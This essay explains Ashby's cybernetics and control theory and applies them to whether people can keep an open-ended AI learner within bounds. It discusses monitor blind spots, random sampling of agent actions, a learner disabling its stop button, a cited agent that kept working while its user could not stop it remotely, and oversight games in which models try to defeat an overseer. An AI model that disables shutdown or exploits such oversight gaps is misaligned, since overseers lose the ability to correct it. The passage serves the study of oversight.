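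Two details of the definition leave room for bounds. The prediction error has to keep rising, but it can rise forever without passing a limit, as the sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on does. The observer also chooses which features of an artefact count towards the error. For example, one observer might try to predict AlphaGo's moves, while another predicts only that every move will be legal. The second observer is never wrong, so AlphaGo is not open-ended for that observer.

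*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) defines an environment as open-ended if a learner can keep improving its performance only by continuing to acquire useful information about the environment, at a rate that does not decline toward zero. Unlimited rewards or infinitely many actions are not enough. For example, a program that can set a furnace to any of infinitely many temperatures may soon find the best one, after which it has nothing more to learn from the choice.

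### Kinds of bound

A simple calculation shows how different the possible guarantees are. It starts with a number *x* between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeats this with each result. Starting from 0.3, the results are roughly 0.84, 0.538, 0.994, 0.022, and 0.088.

The most demanding guarantee is an exact forecast of the whole path. If *x* is written as sin²*θ*, the next value is 4 sin²*θ* cos²*θ*, which equals sin²(2*θ*). Each step therefore doubles the angle and any error in it. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ grows to about 2³³ × 10⁻¹⁰, or 0.86, in 33 steps, and by then the forecast is useless. Better measurement helps very little, since each extra decimal place adds only about 3.3 steps. A forecast 1,000 steps ahead would need a starting value accurate to about 300 decimal places.

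**An invariant set.** This is a stable set in Ashby's sense, one that no step leads out of. Here the interval from 0 to 1 is invariant, and the proof takes one line:

4*x*(1 − *x*) = 1 − (1 − 2*x*)².

If *x* is between 0 and 1, then (1 − 2*x*)² is too, and so is the next value. The proof holds for any number of steps and works without an exact starting value.

**Return within a stated time.** Suppose the overseer wants *x* to stay at or below 0.99. The sequence will sometimes go higher, but the next value is then always below 4 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.04, so the overseer knows that every violation will end after one step.

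**A violation probability below *δ*** (delta) guarantees only that violations are rare enough, where *δ* is the highest acceptable probability. For almost every starting value, the angles spread out evenly in the long run, so *x* is above 0.99 on about 6.4% of steps. An overseer who picks a distant step at random therefore knows that the chance of a violation is about 6.4%, but can't predict which steps will have violations. That would satisfy a *δ* of 10% but not 5%.

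The rule in this example is fixed, but a learner changes its rule. Suppose a learner can replace the 4 with another number *r*, so that *x* becomes *rx*(1 − *x*). The largest possible result is *r*/4. As long as *r* stays between 0 and 4, the learner can keep changing it forever, at every step and by any method, and *x* will never leave the interval. If the learner sets *r* to 4.1, however, a value of 0.5 leads to 1.025, then −0.105, −0.476 and −2.88, and the sequence keeps falling without limit. The overseer needs some way to keep *r* from going above 4, but doesn't need to know how the learner chooses it.

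In practice, these guarantees also differ in who can give them and what they take for granted:

| Guarantee | Variables it covers | Who can give it | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prediction | Every variable in the forecast | Someone who knows the full rule and the starting state | The rule stays known, and errors stay small |
| Invariant set | Those that define the set | A designer who has checked every permitted rule, or an overseer who can block the others | No disturbance is worse than those allowed for |
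| Return within a stated time | Those that define the set, and the time spent outside it | A designer who knows how fast the regulator works | A short violation does no lasting harm |
| Violation probability below *δ* | Those that define a violation | A tester with enough trials, or someone who knows the odds | Future conditions resemble the trials |

Ashby's account of regulation corresponds most closely to the invariant set, since a successful regulator keeps every outcome within the acceptable set. His homeostat gives a weaker guarantee, because its builder can name a time by which most searches for a stable setting will have ended, but not one by which all of them will have. If each new setting independently has a one in ten chance of being stable, about 1% of searches will go past 44 settings (0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097).

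Probabilities also mean little without a period of time. If a furnace in the bottle factory has a one in a million chance of overheating in any given minute, and the minutes are independent, the chance that it overheats at least once in a year of continuous running is about 41%. That figure may be wrong if the scheduling program has changed its behaviour since the engineers estimated the odds.

### The argument from novelty

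The simplest argument that nothing can be both open-ended and predictably bounded has three premises:

1. An open-ended system keeps producing novel behaviour.
2. Nobody can predict novel behaviour in advance.
3. Nobody can guarantee bounds on behaviour that they cannot predict.

It follows that nobody can guarantee bounds on an open-ended system.

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) comes close to this argument. It calls open-ended AI systems "inherently unpredictable" because they are built to generate novelty, and infers that it is difficult to assess in advance whether what they produce will be safe. It does not claim that this is impossible. An ordinary reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error to earn a fixed reward, is easier to anticipate because behaviour that earns more reward is more likely. The paper also describes an agent that lost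 safety-relevant information and continued its task while its user could not stop it remotely. That is a serious failure, but the agent was still pursuing its task, so the case is stronger evidence that safeguards are fragile than that novelty makes systems unpredictable.

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) leaves open whether people can control the creativity of open-ended systems productively and predictably. Hughes and colleagues describe these systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design". This follows from their definition if the observer is trying to predict the features that keep changing.

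The sequence that never leaves the interval from 0 to 1 shows that the third premise is false. Ashby had already explained why such cases are not contradictory. When a searchlight accurately follows an aircraft, its angle relative to the ground varies widely while its angle relative to the aircraft stays at zero. As with the driver on the winding lane, "varying" and "constant" refer to different variables, so both descriptions are true.

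Ashby also showed that holding one variable constant can require another to vary. Let *y* be the direction of the aircraft and *x* the direction of the searchlight. If the aircraft moves, *x* must change in the same way to keep *x* − *y* at zero. An overseer who fixed the searchlight in place would make it more predictable but lose the aircraft. In the bottle factory, a rule against changing the fuel supply would make the controller easier to predict but stop it from correcting the furnace temperature.

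A defender of the argument could reply that the searchlight is too easy a case, because its crew know beforehand which angle matters and can see whether the beam is on the aircraft. A program that invents new chemicals might cause harm through a property nobody had thought to measure. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system could create things with dangerous as well as beneficial uses, and argue that people need at least a partial understanding of what it produces to oversee it. If its products became too complex for anyone to learn from, the system would be no safer, even though it would no longer count as open-ended for human observers under their definition.

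This reply is strong for harms that the overseer cannot name or measure. It is much weaker for a furnace temperature, which the bottle company can measure and limit without knowing what schedule the program will produce next. The conflict between open-ended adaptation and predictable bounds therefore depends on which variables someone can bound, who can do it, what equipment and knowledge they need, and how much freedom the learner loses.

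## The law of requisite variety

To keep an outcome within bounds, a regulator needs enough different responses to counter the disturbances that would push the outcome outside them. Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he derived from a simple game, makes this exact by setting a minimum on how much the outcome will vary, however well the regulator chooses its responses.

### Ashby's game

Two players, D and R, play a game using a table of letters. D first chooses a numbered row. R sees the number and chooses a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R wins if it is *a*.

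| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

With this table R can always win, by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could also force *b* every time, or *c*. But if R had to play α whatever D did, D alone would determine whether the outcome was *b*, *a* or *c*.

R is much worse off in a larger table:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | f | f |
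| 2 | f | e | k |
| 3 | a | k | m |
| 4 | b | b | b |
| 5 | c | q | c |
| 6 | m | h | h |
| 7 | d | d | j |
| 8 | j | p | a |
| 9 | h | n | l |

Suppose R ignores winning and tries only to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible. R can get *k* from each of the first three rows by playing α, γ and β in turn. But no letter appears twice in the same column, so with three columns, R can get the same letter from at most three rows. R therefore needs at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes to cover all nine rows. In general, if a table has *r* rows and *c* columns, and no column repeats a letter, R cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*.

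That is only a minimum, and R can't reach it in this table. Rows 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7 have no letters in common, so they produce five different outcomes whatever R does. The best R can do is limit the outcomes to *k*, *b*, *c*, *h* and *j*. Stacking three copies of the small table, each with its own three letters, makes a table where R can reach the minimum by holding the outcome to one letter per copy. Regulation therefore requires enough responses, but they also have to be the right ones.

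### The law in bits

If we measure variety in bits, the division becomes a subtraction. Writing *V*(D), *V*(R) and *V*(E) for the variety of the disturbances, the regulator's responses and the outcomes, the law is

*V*(E) ≥ *V*(D) − *V*(R).

In the larger table, D has log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of variety and R has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, which leaves at least 1.58 bits, or three outcomes. Ashby's slogan "variety can destroy variety" means that each bit of variety in the regulator can remove at most one bit from the outcome.

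He also proved a version for disturbances that keep coming and are not all equally likely. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that takes probabilities into account. If the possible values of a variable have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its entropy *H* is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47. *H*(R | D) is the uncertainty about the regulator's response that remains for someone who knows the disturbance. The proof has four steps:

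1. *H*(D) + *H*(R | D) = *H*(R) + *H*(D | R), because both sides equal the entropy of D and R taken together.
2. Assume that *H*(E | R) ≥ *H*(D | R). In other words, once the response is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance.
3. Then *H*(D) + *H*(R | D) ≤ *H*(R) + *H*(E | R). The right-hand side is the entropy of R and E taken together, which is never more than *H*(R) + *H*(E).
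4. Therefore *H*(E) ≥ *H*(D) + *H*(R | D) − *H*(R).

The middle term, *H*(R | D), penalizes responses unrelated to the disturbance. If R picks a column at random in the small table, *H*(R) and *H*(R | D) are both 1.58 bits and cancel, so the outcome is as uncertain as if R had done nothing. R does best when the disturbance completely determines the response, which makes the penalty zero.

### The assumption behind the proofs

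Both proofs assume that when the regulator's move is fixed, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. In the game, this is the rule that no column repeats a letter. In the entropy version, it is step 2.

This rule fails in many real situations. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects one of three guests but doesn't know which. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar contains whisky, gin and sherry. The butler needs only two drinks, gin and sherry, to satisfy any of the guests, because sherry suits both Mr A and Mr C.

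The law needs a correction for such cases. If a letter can appear up to *k* times in a column, each outcome can cover *k* times as many rows, and the law becomes

*V*(E) ≥ *V*(D) − *V*(R) − log *k*.

The entropy version gets a similar term, *K*, for the uncertainty that the environment absorbs without help from the regulator:

*H*(E) ≥ *H*(D) + *H*(R | D) − *H*(R) − *K*.

People often leave out this term, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls buffering. The page points out that the popular version of the law, in which a regulator must have at least as much variety as the disturbances, is false in general. Its example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements. With these two actions it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment, because random movement usually takes it somewhere better.

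### Why no experiment can refute the law

Ashby stressed that the law "owes nothing to experiment". It concerns how letters can be arranged in a rectangle, like the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot, so no new circuit or material will violate it.

To apply the law to a real system, someone has to decide what counts as a disturbance, what belongs to the regulator, and how much the environment absorbs. The law doesn't settle any of these. For example, Ashby applied the law to Hitler's control over Germany and wrote that, measured as power of regulation, it came to just one man-power. He added that this claim would have to be tested in the future. Its truth depends heavily on whether Hitler's officials and police count as part of the regulator or as part of what he was trying to regulate.

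### The general and his signallers

To respond to a disturbance, a regulator has to receive information about it and then act on the system. Ashby therefore restated the law as a limit on communication, under which a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1991), a reprint of an earlier paper, he says he found the law before noticing that it was related to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Under Shannon's theorem, the amount of noise a correction channel can remove from a message is limited to the amount of information the channel can carry.

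Simple arithmetic can therefore check whether a regulator has enough capacity. The insect with ten independent dangers faces 10 bits of disturbance a second. If its optic nerve has a hundred fibres carrying 20 bits a second each, it can take in 2,000 bits a second, which is more than enough. If a regulator is known to succeed, its capacity also puts an upper limit on the disturbances it faces. A ship's bridge can signal one of nine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, or about 6.3 bits a second. If that is normally enough to keep the ship safe, then the gusts, traffic and shoals that the crew must respond to normally amount to no more than about 6.3 bits a second.

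Ashby's general is less fortunate. He faces an army of ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, so the disturbance is 10⁷ bits a day. His information comes through ten signallers, each sending 60 letters a minute for 8 hours a day at 2 bits a letter. Together they carry

10 × 60 × 60 × 8 × 2 = 576,000 bits a day,

which is less than 6% of what he would need for complete regulation.

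More signallers would not solve the problem, because the general can dictate orders at only 500 bits a minute for 12 hours a day, or 360,000 bits a day. Even with perfect intelligence about the enemy, he could counter only 3.6% of the variety facing him, since countering all of it would take 333 hours of dictation a day.

The general could still win despite these figures. They are based on the assumption that every bit of enemy manoeuvre affects the outcome, but many manoeuvres may not. Even if they all do, he can choose where to use his 360,000 bits. Ashby makes the same point about an ecologist who cannot control every infection but can decide to concentrate on outbreaks, or on viruses.

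A regulator needs more capacity to steer a system than to hold it steady. In another exercise, someone wants to set the outcome at a rate of 20 bits a second while a disturbance produces 5 bits a second, of which the environment absorbs 3. The regulator must be able to receive at least 20 bits a second from that person and at least 2 from the disturbance, and to send at least 22 to the system. Likewise, the controller in the bottle factory needs more capacity to follow the managers' changing instructions than to hold a single temperature.

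### Ways round a shortage

One way to compensate for a regulator's limited capacity is to block disturbances passively. A tortoise's shell protects it even from attacks it hasn't detected, whereas a fencer has to detect every attack. In terms of the law, the shell increases *K* by making many different bites and blows have the same negligible effect. Thick insulation similarly reduces the number of corrections a furnace has to make when the weather changes. Passive blocking needs no information about disturbances as they happen, but it works only against certain kinds.

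R also needs fewer responses if more outcomes are acceptable. With three acceptable outcomes instead of one, three responses may be enough for nine disturbances. Ashby called this solution "somewhat trivial", but it could be the cheapest one for the bottle company if a furnace can safely run a few degrees hotter or cooler. The company could also pay for a larger regulator, with more sensors and more ways to act.

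The remedy that interested him most was discovering a constraint. He argued that if a regulator's capacity is fixed and the other remedies are unavailable, the only hope is that the disturbances vary less than they seem to. For example, if no two of the insect's ten dangers ever occur together, there are only 11 possible situations in any second (one of the ten dangers, or none) instead of 1,024, and the variety falls from 10 bits to about 3.5. Similarly, if the general discovers that all ten enemy divisions always make the same manoeuvre, the variety he faces falls from ten million bits a day to one million, which is still more than his signallers can report.

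Repetition is a particularly common constraint. Suppose one of three kinds of disturbance affects a water bath each minute. Over a day, there are 3¹⁴⁴⁰ possible sequences, or about 2,282 bits of variety. A designer could never list them all as separate cases, but the same three disturbances keep recurring, so a regulator with three suitable responses can deal with each as it comes.

A constraint is useful only while it holds. An insect that has evolved to deal with one danger at a time may have no response if two arrive in the same second. Someone who regulates a system by relying on its habits could likewise have no response if the system learns new ones.

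### What a bit of information buys

Later researchers worked out more precisely how much a regulator gains from looking at the system it controls. Engineers call control open-loop if it ignores the system's current state, like a handbrake, and closed-loop if it uses measurements of that state. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that each bit a controller gathers can reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than open-loop control could. In symbols,

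Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(X; C).

Here Δ*H* is the reduction in entropy, X is the system's state before the controller acts, and C is the controller's state. *I*(X; C) is their mutual information, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The open-loop term plays much the same role as *K* in Ashby's law, because some actions reduce many possible states to fewer without the controller measuring the state first, as when a brake stops a wheel whatever its speed.

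The proof in the longer paper, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, treats a closed-loop controller as a collection of open-loop ones. Each measurement selects one of them and leaves an average uncertainty of *H*(X | C) about the state. From there the selected controller can do no better than the best open-loop control, so at least *H*(X | C) − Δ*H*(open) remains. Subtracting this from the original *H*(X) gives the limit, since *H*(X) − *H*(X | C) is the mutual information. (For this to work, Δ*H*(open) has to be the best reduction from any starting distribution, because a measurement changes the distribution.)

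The simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, with a controller that can either leave it alone or flip it. If the controller doesn't read the switch first, it can't reduce the uncertainty, because flipping a switch in an unknown position leaves it in an unknown position. If it reads the switch and flips it only when it is at 1, the switch always ends at 0, so one bit of information removes one bit of uncertainty. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the reading provides only 0.53 bits, and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain.

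*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended this analysis to other measures of how bad an outcome is. This is useful because entropy measures only how spread out the outcomes are, so a furnace that always reaches the same dangerous temperature has zero entropy.

### Systems that generate their own disturbances

Keeping an unstable system steady takes a continuing supply of information, even if nothing outside disturbs it. Touchette and Lloyd showed this with the sequence in which *x* becomes *rx*(1 − *x*), using *r* = 3.7825. Left alone, the sequence jumps about without settling. It has a resting point near 0.7355, but any small deviation from it grows. Their controller adjusted *r* slightly whenever the measured value was between 0.725 and 0.745, and this held *x* near the resting point from step 50 to step 150. When they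 switched the controller off, the instability returned at once.

The data-rate theorem specifies exactly how much information a controller needs to stabilise a linear system. Suppose a deviation *x* doubles at every step unless the controller corrects it. *Control Capacity* (2017) pictures *x* as a stack of binary digits. Doubling a binary number moves every digit up one place, so the controller has to cancel the top digit at each step to keep the stack from growing. To do that it must know the digit, which takes one bit per step. If the deviation instead grows by a factor of *a* at each step, the controller can stabilise it with more than log₂ |*a*| bits per step, but not with fewer.

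Exactly one bit is not enough for the doubling system once there is any outside disturbance. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, analysed a system that follows

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *ax*ₙ + *z*ₙ − *u*ₙ,

where *z* is the disturbance and *u* the correction. Suppose the controller knows that *x* is between −*C* and *C*, and that the disturbance is never larger than *B*. A one-bit message tells it which half of the range *x* is in. After the best correction, *x* is within (*a*/2)*C* + *B* of zero. If *a* is 2, this equals *C* + *B*, so the range widens by *B* in each direction at every step. With *C* = 1 and *B* = 0.1, it reaches 11 after a hundred steps and goes on growing.

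With three possible messages (about 1.58 bits) instead of two, the controller learns which third of the range *x* is in. The new limit is (2/3)*C* + *B*, which settles at 3*B*, or 0.3. Kostina and colleagues proved that the smallest number of messages that suffices is *a* rounded down, plus one, so two messages are enough for any growth factor of at least 1 but less than 2.

Their result also covers disturbances that have no maximum size, but with a weaker guarantee. The controller occasionally checks whether *x* has left its expected range and, if it has, searches larger and larger ranges until it finds *x*. This keeps the average size of the deviation finite but does not guarantee that *x* stays within any fixed limit.

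If a system has several deviations that grow independently, the data rates they require add up. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the general rule for linear systems, which is to sum the base-2 logarithms of all the growth factors above one. A system with one deviation that doubles and another that quadruples at each step needs more than 1 + 2 = 3 bits per step. Deviations that shrink on their own add nothing to the sum. For nonlinear systems, holding the state at a point may need a different data rate from keeping it inside a set.

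The most important problem for bounds is keeping the state inside a set. *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control* (2014) proves a data-rate theorem for this problem, but counts only zero-error capacity, the rate at which a channel can carry messages without any errors. Many real channels have some chance of error. According to *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, a controller using such a channel needs an ordinary capacity of at least log₂ of the growth factor, and even then the probability of a large deviation falls slowly, at best as a power of its size. An overseer with an unreliable link to an unstable system may therefore be able to promise that violations will be rare, but not that they will never happen.

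These results quantify Wiener's argument about speed. Controlling a deviation that doubles every hour takes a little over one bit of information an hour, which a person could easily supply. Controlling one that doubles a thousand times a second takes more than a thousand bits a second, which is too fast for any human operator.

### Whether a regulator needs a model

The law specifies how much information a regulator needs but not its internal structure. A later paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), seems to fill this gap, but it proves a much weaker claim than its conclusion that the brain must model its environment.

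In their setting, the system is in some state S, the regulator responds with R, and the two together determine the outcome Z. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of Z as small as possible. The proof has two steps:

1. In any given state S, all the responses that an optimal regulator might make lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, the regulator could make the likelier outcome likelier still by always choosing the response that produces it, and this would lower the entropy.
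2. If several responses lead to the same outcome, the regulator gains nothing by varying them. The simplest optimal regulator therefore always makes the same response to the same state.

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* illustrates the first step with a system that has three equally likely states. The regulator gets outcome *z*₁ in two of them, but in the third it tosses a coin between a response that leads to *z*₁ and one that leads to *z*₃. The outcome is then *z*₁ with probability 5/6 and *z*₃ with probability 1/6, which is an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chose the response that leads to *z*₁ in the third state, the entropy would be zero.

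The theorem thus shows that the simplest optimal regulator doesn't act at random. Conant and Ashby call it a model because its response is a function of the system's state, but a regulator that does the same thing in every state also meets this condition. They acknowledge that other regulators may be equally successful without being models, but dismiss these as unnecessarily complex. The proof also assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, so it doesn't have to infer it. Because success means low entropy, a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F counts as a good regulator.

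John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* looks for conditions under which a regulator really must contain a model. In this version, the regulator receives some information about the system, keeps a summary of it, and only later receives further information that determines which task it faces. Wentworth requires four things:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
- Information arrives in at least two stages.
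- Storing information is costly, so the summary is as small as it can be without harming any decision.
- The possible tasks are varied enough that, whenever two sets of evidence justify different beliefs about the system, at least one task calls for different actions.

Under these conditions, the summary must contain exactly what the early evidence implies about the probability of each state of the system. With less information, the regulator would do badly on some task, and any more would waste storage. For example, a factory controller might read its sensors in the morning but not receive a request for more bottles, lower fuel use or a repair until the afternoon. It has to store everything that could matter to any of these requests. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* builds on Wentworth's work by letting the outcome depend partly on chance, as well as on the system and the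 regulator.

The repair is convincing, but its conditions are strict. The repaired theorem doesn't apply to a thermostat, because a thermostat has one task and hardly needs a memory.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, take another approach that covers even simple regulators. They call an agent a good regulator if it and its environment together have an invariant set within the acceptable states. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about which states its environment might be in, and as updating them when its sensors change. But the beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation, and they may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues use this to explain why many simulated creatures can do their tasks with no apparent model. A furnace controller may likewise keep the temperature within its limits indefinitely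 without containing anything an engineer would recognise as a model of the furnace.

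## Whether a growing learner outruns any fixed overseer

The law of requisite variety seems to rule out lasting bounds on an open-ended learner, because the learner keeps finding new things to do while the people watching it have limited time and attention. Some writers have concluded that people must eventually lose control of any such system.

### The argument from requisite variety

The argument has four premises:

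1. The learner's behaviour is a disturbance, and the overseer is the regulator.
2. The variety of the learner's behaviour grows without limit.
3. The overseer's capacity is fixed.
4. For any given response by the overseer, different behaviours lead to different outcomes, and only a fixed number of outcomes are acceptable.

By the law, the variety of outcomes is at least the learner's variety minus the overseer's. That difference grows without limit, so it eventually exceeds the variety of acceptable outcomes. From then on, the learner has at least one behaviour that the overseer cannot counter.

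The argument is valid, and it can be used to calculate when the overseer fails. Suppose the overseer has 1,024 possible responses and eight outcomes are acceptable. Once the learner has more than 8,192 behaviours (1,024 × 8), the overseer can no longer guarantee an acceptable outcome. If the learner's repertoire doubles every month, doubling the overseer's responses delays this by only a month.

Defenders of the argument point out that it doesn't require a hostile system. A system could report truthfully, spot every potential problem, and refer each decision it is unsure of to a team of people. If those decisions multiply as the system grows, the team will fall behind, even though the system acts to keep people in charge.

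A broader version of the argument applies to any control loop, which must detect effects, model them, predict their consequences, compare the prediction with what people want, and make a correction. Each step misses something, and the losses add up. Correcting the faults a monitor can detect also leaves the others in place, so over many rounds the surviving faults tend to be those it can't detect. This is a real danger for any monitor with a fixed blind spot. However, these limits matter only if people need more control than they can have, and a list of limits doesn't establish that. For example, a thermostat can regulate a room's temperature even though it detects almost nothing else that happens there.

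In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself, because a method that worked there would also work in easier cases. He argues that people could not keep up by merging with machines, because the human brain would become "nothing but a bottleneck" as the machine part improved.

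Yampolskiy also illustrates a dilemma with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without being told to, because it infers that the passenger needs exercise. He concludes that people can keep control or hand it to the machine, but neither choice gives them both control and safety.

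A bound requires much less than full control. All four cars could obey the same speed limit, whoever decides where they stop. Yampolskiy would reply that partial safety is worthless where human extinction is at stake. That is a good reason to demand strict bounds, but it doesn't show that they are impossible. He acknowledges that neither those who think AI is controllable nor those who think it isn't have offered a rigorous proof, and that both mostly state opinions.

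### When different behaviours have the same outcome

The weakest premise is that different behaviours lead to different outcomes. The corrected form of the law subtracts a term, *K*, for the variety that the environment absorbs. If the learner's repertoire doubles but each new behaviour affects the bounded variable in the same way as an old one, *K* rises by one bit along with the learner's variety, and the overseer has nothing new to counter. For example, the bottle factory's scheduling program might find a million ways to divide orders among the furnaces without producing a new furnace temperature.

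The overseer therefore needs only as many responses as there are in the smallest set that includes a suitable response to every behaviour. This number can stay small while the learner grows. If shutting the learner down always leads to an acceptable outcome, that one response is enough, whatever the learner does. In the table for Ashby's game, the "stop" column would have an *a* in every row, however many rows D added.

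An overseer who always chose "stop" would get no use from the learner, so the overseer also has to know when to choose "continue", which may be the hard part. For example, a verdict on whether a new chemical is safe carries only one bit of information, but reaching the right verdict may take years of testing.

The stop button fails if shutting down itself causes damage, as it might with a furnace full of molten glass, or if the harm happens before anyone can press the button. It also fails if the learner finds a way to disable it, which adds rows to the table where the "stop" column no longer has an *a*. Whether a learner would let people stop it is the problem of corrigibility.

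### Ashby's vetoer

Ashby showed how much a regulator can achieve with a signal that says only "good" or "bad". He connected a regulator, R, to a system, T, as follows:

1. R receives "good" when T is in the acceptable set and "bad" when it is not.
2. While R receives "bad", it cannot rest in any state, so it keeps changing and keeps disturbing T.
3. While R receives "good", it stays in whatever state it has reached.
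4. The two together can be at rest only if each of them is at rest. R rests only when it receives "good", and it receives "good" only when T is in the acceptable set.

R therefore vetoes every resting state of T outside the acceptable set. The homeostat's relay vetoes states in the same way. Its two-valued signal can pick one setting from thousands because the relay can repeat it for as long as the search lasts.

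The veto limits where the search can end, but it doesn't stop the program from trying unacceptable options first. Suppose a program picks one of 100 furnace settings at random, and picks again each time the overseer says "bad". If five settings are acceptable, it will make 20 picks on average, 19 of them unacceptable. If one of the unacceptable settings destroys the furnace, the program has a one in six chance of picking it before an acceptable one.

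R and T can also keep cycling through a group of states, some of them bad, without coming to rest. Ashby noted that a designer can make this as unlikely as necessary by giving R many states and many routes between them. An open-ended learner is a harder case because it may never settle on one way of behaving, and the veto guarantees nothing about a system that never rests. An overseer could veto each new behaviour before the learner tries it, but would then have to judge plans instead of results.

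Judging by results also has a limit. Ashby argued that a regulator that gets information about disturbances only through their effect on the outcome can never be perfect, because the steadier it holds the outcome, the less information it receives about the disturbances. This hardly matters for a water-bath, where a small drop in temperature gives enough warning to prevent a large one, but it is a serious problem when the first error is already a disaster.

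### A thousand agents and 480 verdicts

Suppose the bottle company runs 1,000 AI agents day and night, and each takes 100 actions an hour. Together they take 2.4 million actions a day. One employee oversees them and gives one verdict a minute for eight hours, or 480 a day. That is one verdict for every 5,000 actions, and she would need more than 13 years to judge a single day's actions one by one.

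She could check actions at random instead:

| Share of actions that are harmful | Harmful actions a day | Chance that 480 checks find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24,000 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2,400 | 38% |
| 0.01% | 240 | 5% |
| One action in the whole day | 1 | 0.02% |

If she finds nothing wrong all day, she can be 95% confident only that there were fewer than about 15,000 harmful actions. So she can't guarantee that agents will never do something that only human judgment can recognise. An automatic screen could choose which actions she sees, but it would have to raise very few false alarms. If it flagged just 1% of harmless actions, she would receive about 24,000 false alarms a day, 50 times as many as she could handle.

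She can still enforce some bounds easily. Suppose the warehouse takes at least ten days to fill, even with every furnace at full output. If she checks the stock once a day and halts production when there is room for less than one more day's output, the warehouse will never overflow, whatever the agents do in their 2.4 million actions. She can also detect and correct a common fault if it must happen many thousands of times before it does serious harm.

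A verdict can rule out more when it covers a whole group. Ashby imagined searching for one particular atom among the roughly 10⁷³ in the visible universe. Checking a million atoms a second would take a number of centuries too long to write across a page. Asking one question a second, with each answer halving the remaining candidates, would take just over four minutes. In the same way, 480 yes-or-no verdicts could in principle pick one policy for the agents out of 2⁴⁸⁰. But the employee would have to answer a question about half of all the policies at once, and in most cases nobody knows how to do that.

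*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes audits that would also examine work in large units. A single "contribution" might include hundreds of agent runs. Auditors would question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on that contribution. If a quarter of contributions would fail such an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. No laboratory has tried the scheme yet, and it is meant to catch a general loss of understanding, not a single bad action.

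Bodkin and colleagues also measured human review in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code submitted by regular contributors rose by a median of 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, and the share of changes without detected AI use that were reviewed stayed at about 80%. Even so, reviewers seem to be giving each line of code less attention as output grows.

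### Amplifying the overseer

An overseer's capacity may not stay fixed, because one regulator can build another. Ashby's example is a team of twenty men who have to keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They can't adjust the controls in every room by hand, but they may be able to keep 2,000 air-conditioners in working order. A doctor who keeps the twenty men healthy could claim to add a third level of regulation.

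The gain can be measured. Suppose a water bath needs 100 corrections a day, each a one-bit choice between raising and lowering the temperature. That comes to 36,500 bits a year. If someone can build a thermostat by making 1,000 bits' worth of choices, those choices replace a year's 36,500 bits of corrections, an amplification of about 36 times.

This doesn't break the law of requisite variety, because the extra capacity comes from elsewhere. Ashby compared an amplifier to a boy who can lift heavy weights because his father lifts them for him. The air-conditioners get much of their information directly from the rooms, not through the mechanics. But the scheme relies on disturbances that repeat, and a learner that keeps producing new kinds of disturbance may keep requiring new regulators.

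AI systems could be those regulators, but then someone has to oversee them too. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight: how can people, or weaker AI systems that they trust, supervise stronger ones? Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied it with four games between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight, both played by language models. They rated the models' general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where the weaker of two players 400 points apart wins about one game in eleven. They then fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each role, and used the lines to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against an opponent 400 points stronger:

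| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
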